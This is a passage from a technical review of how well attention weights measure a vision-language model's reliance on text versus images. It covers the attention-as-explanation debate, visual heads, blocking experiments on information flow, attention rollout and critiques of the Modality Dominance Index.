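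The norm also leaves out the residual path and what later layers do to the vector. It still counts image information held in a text token as text. Kobayashi and colleagues left the analysis of a whole transformer to future work.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

When Cao and colleagues published their score, researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute with experiments on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions. A single set of attention weights then combined the resulting vectors into one, so there were no heads or layers to average over.

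Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the effect of deleting words one at a time. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own. They suggest that the correlation is lower for recurrent networks because the vector at each position also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on the word "waste" applies to that information too.

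They also expected different weights to produce different predictions, but shuffling the weights while holding the rest of the network fixed often changed the output very little. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For one negative film review, they could move the weight from "waste" to "was" and still get the same prediction. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, however, a few words were decisive, and changing the weights did change the output.

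Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second set of experiments, in which Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without the part of the network that normally computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many different weightings produce the same number.

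Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They trained models with equal weights on every word to see whether attention was useful. Attention made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets from the later tests. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less striking.

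Next, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The adversary's weights came from a single network that had to work for the whole dataset, whereas Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores.

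| | Original model | Trained with equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, original's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

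The original weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets. The adversaries' weights were mostly of little help, even though the adversaries could predict as accurately as the original models. On IMDb, one adversary with clearly different attention had an F1 score of 0.906.

The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. The adversaries show that a model can make the same predictions with quite different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace found. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the output, or only plausible to a person. They advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

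*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that the dispute had overlooked saliency methods, an obvious alternative to attention. These methods exist to give faithful importance scores for inputs, and the paper argues that researchers who want such scores have no reason to prefer attention.

### What carries over to modality shares

The finding that many weightings give the same prediction applies only partly to modalities. Moving weight from "waste" to "was" changes the explanation of a prediction about a film review but leaves the total weight on text unchanged. Undermining a modality share in the same way would require moving weight from text to image without changing the predictions. The 2019 experiments used only text, so they don't show whether this is possible.

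The problem of mixed vectors applies fully to UNITER, because its 12 layers blend words with image regions, much as a recurrent network blends neighbouring words. The test with equal weights is also easy to adapt. If a multimodal model does just as well when trained with equal attention weights, its learned weights can't explain much about its performance.

Correlating attention with ablation results is less useful for modalities than for words. Text and image can be ranked in only two ways, so the ranking by attention share would match the ranking by ablation half the time by chance. Comparing many models or many individual cases would give stronger evidence.

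A modality share is informative only if it is faithful. Plausibility alone doesn't help much, because a reader can judge whether "waste" is a sensible reason for calling a review negative but has no similar way to judge whether a model should have used 60% text.

### Heads that carry visual information

Later work has mostly tried to find the heads that matter for images instead of averaging over all of them. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, measured how much attention each head gave the image in nine models from the LLaVA family, using 5,700 questions that required counting objects. They found that "visual heads" clustered in certain layers, and that only models built on the same language model had largely the same visual heads.

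However, total attention to the image did not consistently identify these heads on other benchmarks. Bi and colleagues therefore added a measure of concentration, which is high when a head focuses on a small part of the image. A head's modality share is the same whether the head spreads 0.6 of its attention over 576 image tokens or puts that 0.6 on a single object.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, mapped all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and also found that a subset received most of the image attention. They call a head visually sensitive if its image attention is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer. Because this threshold is relative, some heads will pass it in almost any layer where attention varies, so the label alone doesn't show that a head has a special function. Better evidence is that, in the middle layers,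 these heads focused on the parts of the picture relevant to the question. In later layers, attention drifted towards areas that the least visually sensitive heads had attended to at the start. Yang and colleagues reduced errors about image content by steering attention in the later layers back towards the relevant areas.

Amplifying selected heads can also improve a model's answers. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) selected heads in early layers that attend mostly to the image and heads in late layers that attend mostly to text. They multiplied the outputs of both groups by a number slightly above one, without retraining. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks. This figure combines the effects of both groups, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the image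 heads. The choice of layers also mattered, with a gap of 27.4% between the best and worst settings. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which pruning the heads with the most image attention harmed performance on visual tasks more than pruning random heads.

The most direct comparison of attention with effect is *WISH*, by Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026). For each word that a model generates, they estimate how much its score would fall if one head could no longer attend to the image. Let $A_j$ be the head's attention to token $j$, $G_j$ the rate at which the word's score rises with that attention, and $\bar G$ the average of $G_j$ over all tokens, weighted by attention. For a set of image tokens $R$, the estimated drop is

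$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

The formula subtracts $\bar G$ because blocked attention goes to the remaining tokens, which may be just as useful. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on an image token with $G = 1$ and 0.4 on a text token with $G = 0$. Then $\bar G$ is 0.6, and the estimated drop is $0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.6$. If the text token also had $G = 1$, the estimated drop would be zero, although the head would still put 0.6 of its attention on the image token.

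Wahba and colleagues ranked the heads by this estimate, counting only image tokens that support the word, and kept the top ones. For the word "sheep" in one caption, they kept 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. They then blocked the selected heads' attention to the image in six vision-language models. On COCO image captions, the log-probability of a word for an object fell by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model, which is equivalent to multiplying the word's probability by between 0.59 and 0.17. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

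When Wahba and colleagues instead chose the heads with the most total attention to the image, or heads that attended to the correct object, the effect was on average no more than 37% as large. Selection by estimated effect had an obvious advantage in a test that measures effect, but the result for total attention is still informative. It fits Park and colleagues' finding that removing heads with the right attention pattern but an uninformative output has only a modest effect.

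Selecting heads also produced better maps of where the evidence for a word lies in the picture. Maps from the selected heads had an average overlap score of 36.6 out of 100 with the object the word named. Maps that combined every head with a positive estimated effect scored 26.5, even though these included all the selected heads.

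## Averaging over layers: image information that travels through text tokens

The heads in a layer work in parallel, but the layers work in sequence, each using the vectors produced by the layer below. Image information can therefore enter a word's vector in one layer and move from there to the answer in a later one. An average over layers counts that second step as attention to text. The more image information takes this route, the more misleading the average is. Researchers have traced the route by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens.

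### Blocking attention a few layers at a time

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied four models from the LLaVA family. These models place the image tokens before the words of the question and pass the whole sequence to a language model. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information can move from the image to the question but not back. The vector at the last position of the prompt produces the first token of the answer.

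The questions came from GQA, a dataset of photographs with questions that often require some reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used six types, with about 920 examples of each. Three types ask the model to choose between two options, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The others ask where an object is, what two objects have in common, or whether certain objects are present. For each model, the researchers analysed only the questions it answered correctly.

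To block a connection, they set the attention scores between the two groups of tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Those weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. They blocked a window of nine neighbouring layers, moved the window through the model and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed:

$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

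Here $p_1$ is the probability before blocking and $p_2$ the probability after it. A change of −60% would lower a probability from 0.90 to 0.36. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked connection | Layers with an effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | about 0 to 4 | −60% on average |
| Image to question | around 10 | −21% on average for four question types, less for two |
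| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about −30% |
| Image to last position | almost none | slight drop for questions about where an object is |

Image information thus reaches the question tokens in two stages and then moves from them to the last position. To see what moves at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches containing the objects relevant to the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the relevant patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the picture to the question tokens and later adds details about the relevant objects. The conclusion is less secure for the first stage, where the other patches may matter more simply because there are more of them.

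The percentages depend heavily on the width of the window. The supplement to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* repeats the experiment for one question type with windows of 1 to 15 layers. With a single layer blocked, the largest drop was about 20% for image to question and only 2% or 3% for question to last position. With 15 layers blocked, the drops were about 70% and 60%. So the experiments show where information moves, but the percentages can't be read as shares of the total flow.

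The other three models followed the same order, although in Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b the two image-to-question stages could be distinguished only after the patches were separated. The indirect route through the question also seems to be specific to images. When the underlying language model was given detailed captions instead of a picture, the last position took information directly from the captions in the lower layers.

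In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every image token from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, and accuracy stayed the same. An average over those layers would give the image an attention share of zero, even though the model still relied on the image to answer questions.

### Adding up the paths

Suppose the answer token puts 0.1 of its attention on the image and 0.9 on a word, and that this word had put 0.8 of its own attention on the image in an earlier layer. Ignoring the residual path, the image's total along all paths is

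$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

The answer token's own attention weight on the image is only 0.1. Averaging the image weights from the two steps gives 0.45, which is also wrong, because the steps are sequential and their weights have to be multiplied.

A low weight on the image in late layers can therefore mean either that the model isn't using the image or that image information has already moved into the text tokens. Either could explain the falling image attention in *Buried in Textual Debt* and the low image attention that Shanbhag and colleagues measured in PaliGemma-3B. Supporting a claim about how much a model relies on the image would require testing how much image information the text tokens already held.

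### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to calculate totals along all paths. It needs only the attention weights and has three steps.

First, it averages the heads in each layer $l$ to give a matrix $W_l$, whose row $i$ lists the weights that token $i$ puts on every token. Next, it allows for the residual path by mixing this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token draws only on itself:

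$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Finally, it multiplies the matrices from the top layer down to the first:

$$R = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Matrix multiplication takes the product of the weights along each path and adds these products together. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this by writing out a small case. The answer token's row in $R$ gives each input token's share, and summing the shares of the image tokens gives a modality share.

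The residual path changes the earlier example considerably. Suppose that in the first layer the word puts its remaining 0.2 on itself, while the image token and the answer token attend only to themselves. After mixing with the identity matrix, the word draws 0.4 from the image and 0.6 from itself. In the second layer, the answer token draws 0.05 from the image, 0.45 from the word and 0.5 from itself. The image's share is then

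$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.23$$

The word's share is 0.27, and the answer token's own starting vector accounts for the remaining 0.50. If the residual path carried 20% of each vector instead of half, the image's share would be 0.54. We can't determine which figure is more accurate from the attention weights alone, because the correct share depends on how long the residual vector is compared with what attention adds to it.

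Rollout also treats each attention weight as the proportion of information transferred. By doing so, rollout ignores the value vectors, so an attention sink counts in full, and two contributions that cancel out count as a large one. It also leaves out each layer's feed-forward step, which can amplify some information and suppress the rest. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models in which every token can attend to every other, and they warn that where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, it is biased towards the start of the sequence unless the analyst corrects for this. In LLaVA the image comes before the question, so an uncorrected rollout would tend to overstate the image's share.

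Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model with six layers of eight heads, which predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the summary token's attention in the last layer was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Raw weights from the first layer did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69, because vectors have not yet mixed there.

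Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost disappeared with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on judging sentiment. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance. Rollout corrects a real error in raw attention weights, but these tests are weak support for using it to measure how much a large multimodal model relies on each input.

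The same paper proposes a second method, attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the maximum flow from an input to the answer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example without a residual path, the image gets $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$ and the word gets 0.2. These add up to 1.1, so they are not shares of a whole.

### Averaging before multiplying

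Rollout has to run on each input separately before averaging the results. Suppose that on half the pictures in a test set, a word puts all its attention on the image and the answer token then puts all its attention on that word. On the other half, both weights are zero. The product of the two weights is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its mean is 0.5. Averaging each weight over the test set first gives 0.5 for both steps, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25.

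The missing 0.25 is the covariance between the weights in the two steps, like the covariance between SCOUT's gates and feature sizes. The product of the averages can also be too high. If the answer token attended to the word only on pictures where the word had not attended to the image, the path would carry no image information, but the product would still be 0.25. Published tables of mean attention per layer are therefore not enough to reconstruct a rollout.

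Averaging over the tokens of a modality causes the same problem on a single input. Suppose one word in a ten-word question puts 0.8 of its attention on the image and the others put none, so the mean is 0.08. If the answer token puts 0.9 of its attention on that word and none on the other words, the path through it carries $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Multiplying the answer token's total attention to text by the mean gives $0.9 \times 0.08 = 0.072$, a tenth of the correct figure.

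Real models concentrate image information in this way. For questions that offered two options for an attribute or category, Zhang and colleagues found that the second stage brought much more image information to the correct option than to the wrong one. The last position also received information mainly from the options. In a question about a wooden door, much of the image information would therefore pass through the word "wood", and averaging over all the words in the question would dilute it.

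Averaging the heads before multiplying, as rollout does, is less of a problem. All the heads in one layer add their outputs to the same vector, and every head in the next layer takes that vector as input. Under rollout's assumptions, the mean of the products over all pairs of heads therefore equals the product of the two layers' means. This equality fails only to the extent that a head uses its input selectively, for example by responding mainly to the output of one particular earlier head.

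### Which layers carry the information

Two other studies of LLaVA models used different measures and mostly agree with Zhang and colleagues about the early layers. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the model's error changes with that weight:

$$I_l = \Big|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\Big|$$

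In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the flow from image tokens to the user's instruction scored higher than the flow among image tokens in layers 1 to 3, and lower in layers 8 to 16. Yin and colleagues propose that the image tokens pass most of their information to the instruction early and later pool the rest. Blocking the connection to the instruction in the first five layers changed the predictions most, which supports the first part of this proposal.

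The evidence for the second half is weaker. For each pair of layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Yin and colleagues measured the damage from blocking attention among image tokens and the damage from blocking attention from the instruction to the image, then took the logarithm of the first divided by the second. The result was about −0.5 in the early layers and approached 1.2 in the deeper ones. But this ratio can rise because blocking attention from the instruction to the image does less damage, even if blocking attention among image tokens never does much.

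Their method for speeding up the model gives more practical evidence. It discards half of the image tokens at layer 2 and three quarters of the remainder at layer 8, leaving 72 of the original 576. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was 68.3% with this pruning and 67.9% without it.

In an earlier study, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) used a measure that includes the value vectors. This measure, the attention contribution, is the weighted vector that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, summed over heads. Basu and colleagues applied it to factual questions about pictures, such as which city "this building" is in. The contribution from the image to the words that refer to it was highest in the first attention layer, and the contribution from those words to the last position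 was highest in layers 16 and 17.

| | Model | Image to text | Text to last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13b | layers 0–4, then around 10 | middle layers |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | layers 1–3 | – |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | first attention layer | layers 16–17 |

The three studies agree that image information reaches the text tokens within the first few layers. The two that traced it through later layers found that it reaches the last position around the middle of the network. The studies differ on the layers around the tenth, where Zhang and colleagues found a second transfer to the question and Yin and colleagues found mostly exchange among image tokens. Both can be true, since the first result concerns the size of one effect and the second compares two effects.

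Measures that include the value vectors still need to be checked with interventions. Basu and colleagues found that the last 36 or so image tokens made the largest contributions, and suggested that these tokens might summarise the picture. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested this by blocking the last row of image tokens from attending to the others, which had minimal effect. The contributions in layers 16 and 17 were also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the model's own confidence.

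### The direct route from image to answer

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* also found that blocking the last position from reading an object's image tokens in the middle and late layers clearly harmed performance. This suggests that some image information reaches the answer directly, a route that Zhang and colleagues had found to be negligible.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, explain the disagreement by showing that models have both routes. They ran a model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, then replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer of the first run with those from the second. The words were identical, so the vectors could differ only in what they had taken from the pictures. This is a cleaner test than blocking the question,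 which also hides the question's words from the last position.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs. The first column of figures shows how often the answer followed the replaced text vectors instead of the image tokens. The other two columns show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked a connection in all layers.

| Task | Answer follows the text vectors | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked |
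|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position of two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but it usually judged positions by reading image information from the question tokens. In simple drawings of coloured shapes, it read positions directly from the image tokens too. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on image information in the question tokens to name objects. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types list two options, which may have made this indirect route more prominent in their results.

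The model normally uses the direct route to name objects, but blocking that route did not reduce its accuracy. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to the text route acting as a backup. They also replaced the picture with random noise while keeping the question tokens' vectors from a run with the real picture, and the model still named the object correctly in 82% of cases. They conclude that blocking can show what a model is able to do without a connection, while replacing vectors shows what it normally uses. The small effect of blocking the connection from the image to the last position in LLaVA therefore doesn't prove that LLaVA did not use that connection.

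The text route seems to be essential in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the route from the image to the question cut the model's accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture, while blocking the direct route lowered it by only half a percentage point.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that when the answer position is blocked from reading the question, tokens between the two can still pass the question's content along. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that such tokens matter for images too. When they asked models to name the main object in a picture, image information went to the final token and to the label that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and almost none went to the question's words. Restricting the flow to those two destinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B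 preserved 97.7% of the answer's score relative to a version that kept only the most important heads.

The label belongs to the prompt's fixed template, so an analyst might reasonably count it as text or leave it out of a modality share. Image information that passes through the label would then be counted as text or not counted at all. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) finds that in a conversation, the tokens of earlier questions about a scene also pass visual information on to later questions.

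## Dividing attention by token count: the Modality Dominance Index

Images and videos take up so many tokens that total attention and average attention per token can rank the modalities differently. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average. (Huyu Wu's team is not the one that studied translation gates.) The paper compares text with images, video, audio, time series and graphs across ten model-benchmark pairs, and concludes that text dominates in every task except the graph task.

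### Two indices and the totals behind them

For each token that the model generates, Wu and colleagues average its attention over all heads and a few chosen layers, then rescale the weights on the input tokens so that they sum to one. Adding these weights over all generated tokens gives a total $A_T$ for text and $A_O$ for the other modality. If the input has $n_T$ text tokens and $n_O$ others, the Modality Dominance Index (MDI) and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) are

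$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T/n_T}{A_O/n_O}, \qquad \mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{n_T/(n_T+n_O)}$$

The MDI is the ratio of the attention an average text token receives to the attention an average token of the other modality receives. The AEI divides text's share of attention by its share of tokens. Both equal 1 when attention is spread evenly over all tokens, which gives them a sensible baseline that a plain total of attention lacks.

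Suppose 100 text tokens and 900 image tokens each receive half of the attention. The MDI is (0.5/100)/(0.5/900) = 9, and the AEI is 0.5/0.1 = 5. With five times as many image tokens and the same equal split, the MDI is 45 and the AEI is 23. The reason is easier to see if the MDI is written as a product:

$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T}{A_O} \times \frac{n_O}{n_T}$$

The first factor compares the attention totals, and the second depends only on the token counts. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) uses a ratio of totals without the second factor. That ratio would be 1 in both examples.

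VideoLLaMA3-7B has the highest index in the main comparison, 157.53 on a video benchmark, even though video tokens received 50.9% of the input attention in the same layers. Text and video split the attention almost evenly, so nearly the whole index comes from the input having roughly 160 video tokens for every text token.

| Model and input | MDI, last two layers | Share of input attention on text |
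|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 157.53 | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image | 33.10 | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image | 15.63 | 71.6% |
| GraphGPT-7B, graph | 0.20 | 86% |

GraphGPT has the lowest index and puts the most attention on text. Its input is almost all text, so each of the few graph tokens can receive a lot of attention even though their total is small.

Wu and colleagues report the indices for only the first two, middle two and last two layers, which they label early, middle and late. This leaves out 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. They write that text dominance typically grows with depth. The index rises from the early to the middle layers in nine of the ten pairings (for the graph task it stays at 0.14), but in four it then falls. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it rises from 9.33 to 92.21, then falls to 24.46.

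The index, like a modality's total share of attention, stays the same whether that attention is spread over all of an image's tokens or falls on a single one.

Attention sinks can also distort the text average. Suppose that, in the example with 900 image tokens, 0.4 of text's 0.5 share of attention goes to a single meaningless token at the start of the prompt. Dropping that token would lower the MDI from 9 to 1.8. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (Park, Li and Qiu, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, after the second layer of LLaVA, an image token receives only 0.21% of the attention that a system-prompt token receives. The system prompt is a fixed instruction that precedes every question, so text can have a high average even when the question itself receives little attention.

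Park, Li and Qiu also gave models the same passages as speech and as pictures of the printed page. Speech received more attention on all 40 passages, with 2.3 times the page's total share in the second layer of Qwen3-Omni-30B. Speech also received more per token, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the conclusion here.

### Copying the same tokens

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance to attention dilution. They argue that images, video and audio produce many redundant tokens, and that attention spreads thinly over them. To test this, they kept the text fixed and repeated the other modality's tokens five or ten times.

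| Input | MDI with one copy | Five copies | Ten copies | Increase with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 | 7.5 times |
| Time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 | 4.6 times |
| Graph | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 6.8 times |

These values are for the last two layers. The index rises every time, as the hypothesis predicts, but two simple cases help interpret the size of the rise.

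In the first case, the model gives every copy the same attention score as the original. The softmax then lowers the weight on every token, text included, by the same factor. The index doesn't change, but the copied input's total share of attention rises and the text's falls. If 100 text tokens and 100 audio tokens start with half of the attention each, ten copies of the audio would together receive 91%. *Spread Too Thin* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for vision transformers, where enlarging a picture multiplies the image patches but not the summary token. Its correction for $m$ exact copies adds $\ln m$ to the scores of the uncopied tokens, which restores their original share.

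In the second case, the model keeps each modality's total share constant. Each copy then receives a tenth of the original's attention, and the index rises exactly tenfold.

All three results with ten copies fall between these cases. Each copied token lost attention relative to a text token, but the copied input as a whole gained attention relative to the text. (With five copies, the audio index rose 5.8 times, so in that one case the audio's total share fell slightly.) For the graph result, Wu and colleagues describe a model that changes from favouring the graph to favouring text as its index passes 1, but the same figures imply that text's total share fell from 86% to about 81%. The 81% is an estimate, because the published indices are averages over many questions, but text's share clearly fell.

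The index would have stayed constant in this experiment if only the softmax arithmetic were involved, so the model must give the copies lower scores relative to text than it gave the originals. It may be responding to the repetition, the copies' later positions or the longer sequence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of a longer sequence and repeated content.

They also suggest that the form of the task matters. In the time-series task, for example, the text contains the numbers needed to convert the normalised series back to its original scale. The model needs this information, so calling its attention to text a bias towards language would be misleading.

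### Questions with high and low indices

High attention to text might be reasonable if the model ignored images only when they were unhelpful. To check, Wu and colleagues sorted questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's index on each question. They then measured accuracy in each group with and without the image.

| Group | MDI | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
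|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index | 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Highest index | 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% |

Removing the image lowered the score by 20 points where the index was highest and raised it by 5 points where the index was lowest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model misallocates its attention, because it attends least to the image when the image is most useful.

But the model must have been using the image in the high-index group, because accuracy there fell from 30% to 10%. If the index measured reliance on text, this group's accuracy should have fallen the least. The simpler conclusion is that attention per token does not measure reliance. Image information may also have reached the answer through the text tokens, as it did in the blocking experiments on LLaVA, so low attention to the image in the last two layers need not reduce accuracy.

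Question length could also explain the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens, so when text and image split the attention equally, a question with 50 text tokens has an index of 11.5 and one with 300 has 1.9. Sorting by the index therefore tends to put short questions in the top group. Short questions may also need the image more, because their text gives less information. Comparing questions of similar length would separate the two explanations.

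The groups may also be very small. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with groups of 20 questions. In that case, the 20-point drop is a net loss of four correct answers. If the model lost four and gained none, that is as lopsided as four fair coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight.

Only the misallocation reading predicts that more attention to the image would improve accuracy, especially on the high-index questions. No one has tested this on those groups, but *EgoArgus* (2026) ran a more general test on Qwen3.5-2B, adding the same constant to the attention score of every visual token. Moderate changes had little effect on most types of question, while a strong increase cut accuracy on questions that needed both pictures and dialogue from about 67% to 36.8%. This shows that moving the index towards 1 does not in itself improve accuracy,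 but it doesn't rule out misallocation, since a uniform increase also amplifies attention to irrelevant parts of the picture.

Low attention per image token may also be harmless if, as Shanbhag and colleagues propose, image tokens arrive with their meaning largely formed and so need less processing than text tokens. When the researchers replaced selected image tokens in PaliGemma-3B with the text tokens closest in meaning, attention to those positions rose substantially throughout the network. They argue that the meaning hadn't changed, so the type of token must account for the rise. But the closest text token may be a poor match for an image patch, and a stray word among image tokens may attract attention because it is unusual. The attention a token receives also measures how much other tokens read from it, not how much processing it needs. The swap is better evidence that attention depends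 on the type of token than that image tokens need less processing.

### Removing image tokens

If redundant tokens cause text dominance, removing them should reduce it. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and retested the model on MMMU-Pro. They compared random removal with informed selection, which uses attention to choose which tokens to keep.

| Image tokens kept | Accuracy | MDI, last two layers |
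|---|---|---|
| All | 33.23% | 15.63 |
| 10%, informed selection | 33.70% | 3.46 |
| 10%, random | 30.29% | 3.49 |

Informed selection made the model 3.5 times faster and preserved accuracy, which is good evidence that most of the image tokens were redundant for these questions. But the index was practically the same after informed and random removal, while accuracy differed by 3.4 points. Accuracy depended on which tokens remained, and the index doesn't measure that.

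The figures imply that the image's share of the attention fell from 28% to about 15%, even though the index moved towards balance. If the share had stayed the same, removing 90% of the image's tokens would have lowered the index tenfold, to about 1.6, but it fell only 4.5-fold.

A smaller cut to video tokens shows the effect of token count even more clearly. On 2,000 questions from the video benchmark MVBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an index of 523.83 and an accuracy of 61%. Halving the video tokens without changing their total share of attention would give an index of 261.92. Informed selection gave 271.68 with 64% accuracy, and random selection gave 313.70 with 58%. The smaller number of tokens therefore explains almost the entire fall under informed selection. The gain in accuracy is evidence for the selection method, but it doesn't show that a lower index caused the improvement.

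The current version of *When Language Overrules* describes both indices as "diagnostic statistics of attention allocation, not causal measures of modality importance". An earlier version interpreted the lower index after compression as a shift away from "strong reliance on text input". The newer wording fits the evidence better, although the paper still describes text-dominant models as under-utilising other inputs.

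### The index as a target

Other researchers have since used a lower index as a sign of success. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) presents MoIR, a method that finds the least informative features in each modality's tokens and blends in the corresponding features of the other modality. The paper compares the accuracy and MDI of models fine-tuned with and without MoIR.

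| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without MoIR | With MoIR | MDI without MoIR | With MoIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 73.68% | 70.53% | 198.49 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMBench-Video | 52.38% | 60.87% | 296.96 | 328.41 |

On ScienceQA, the index more than halved and accuracy fell. On the video benchmark, the index and accuracy both rose. These are two of twelve configurations, and in others the index fell while accuracy improved, so the index is an unreliable guide to accuracy in either direction. (The video accuracies are probably based on very few questions, since 52.38% is 11 out of 21 and 60.87% is 14 out of 23.)

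The index can also make a modest change in allocation look large. On ScienceQA, the published MDI and AEI values together imply that text received about 96% of the attention without MoIR and 92% with it. The index halves because its denominator, the image's share, doubled from 4% to 8%. Even these percentages are hard to interpret, because MoIR mixes the modalities before they reach the language model.

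Kim and colleagues also tested directly how much the model relied on the picture, using VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. They replaced each picture with random noise and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. The proportion fell from 62.13% without MoIR to 29.63% with it. The answers therefore became much more sensitive to the picture, but the MDI fell by only 6% to 10% in the three configurations they tried on this benchmark.

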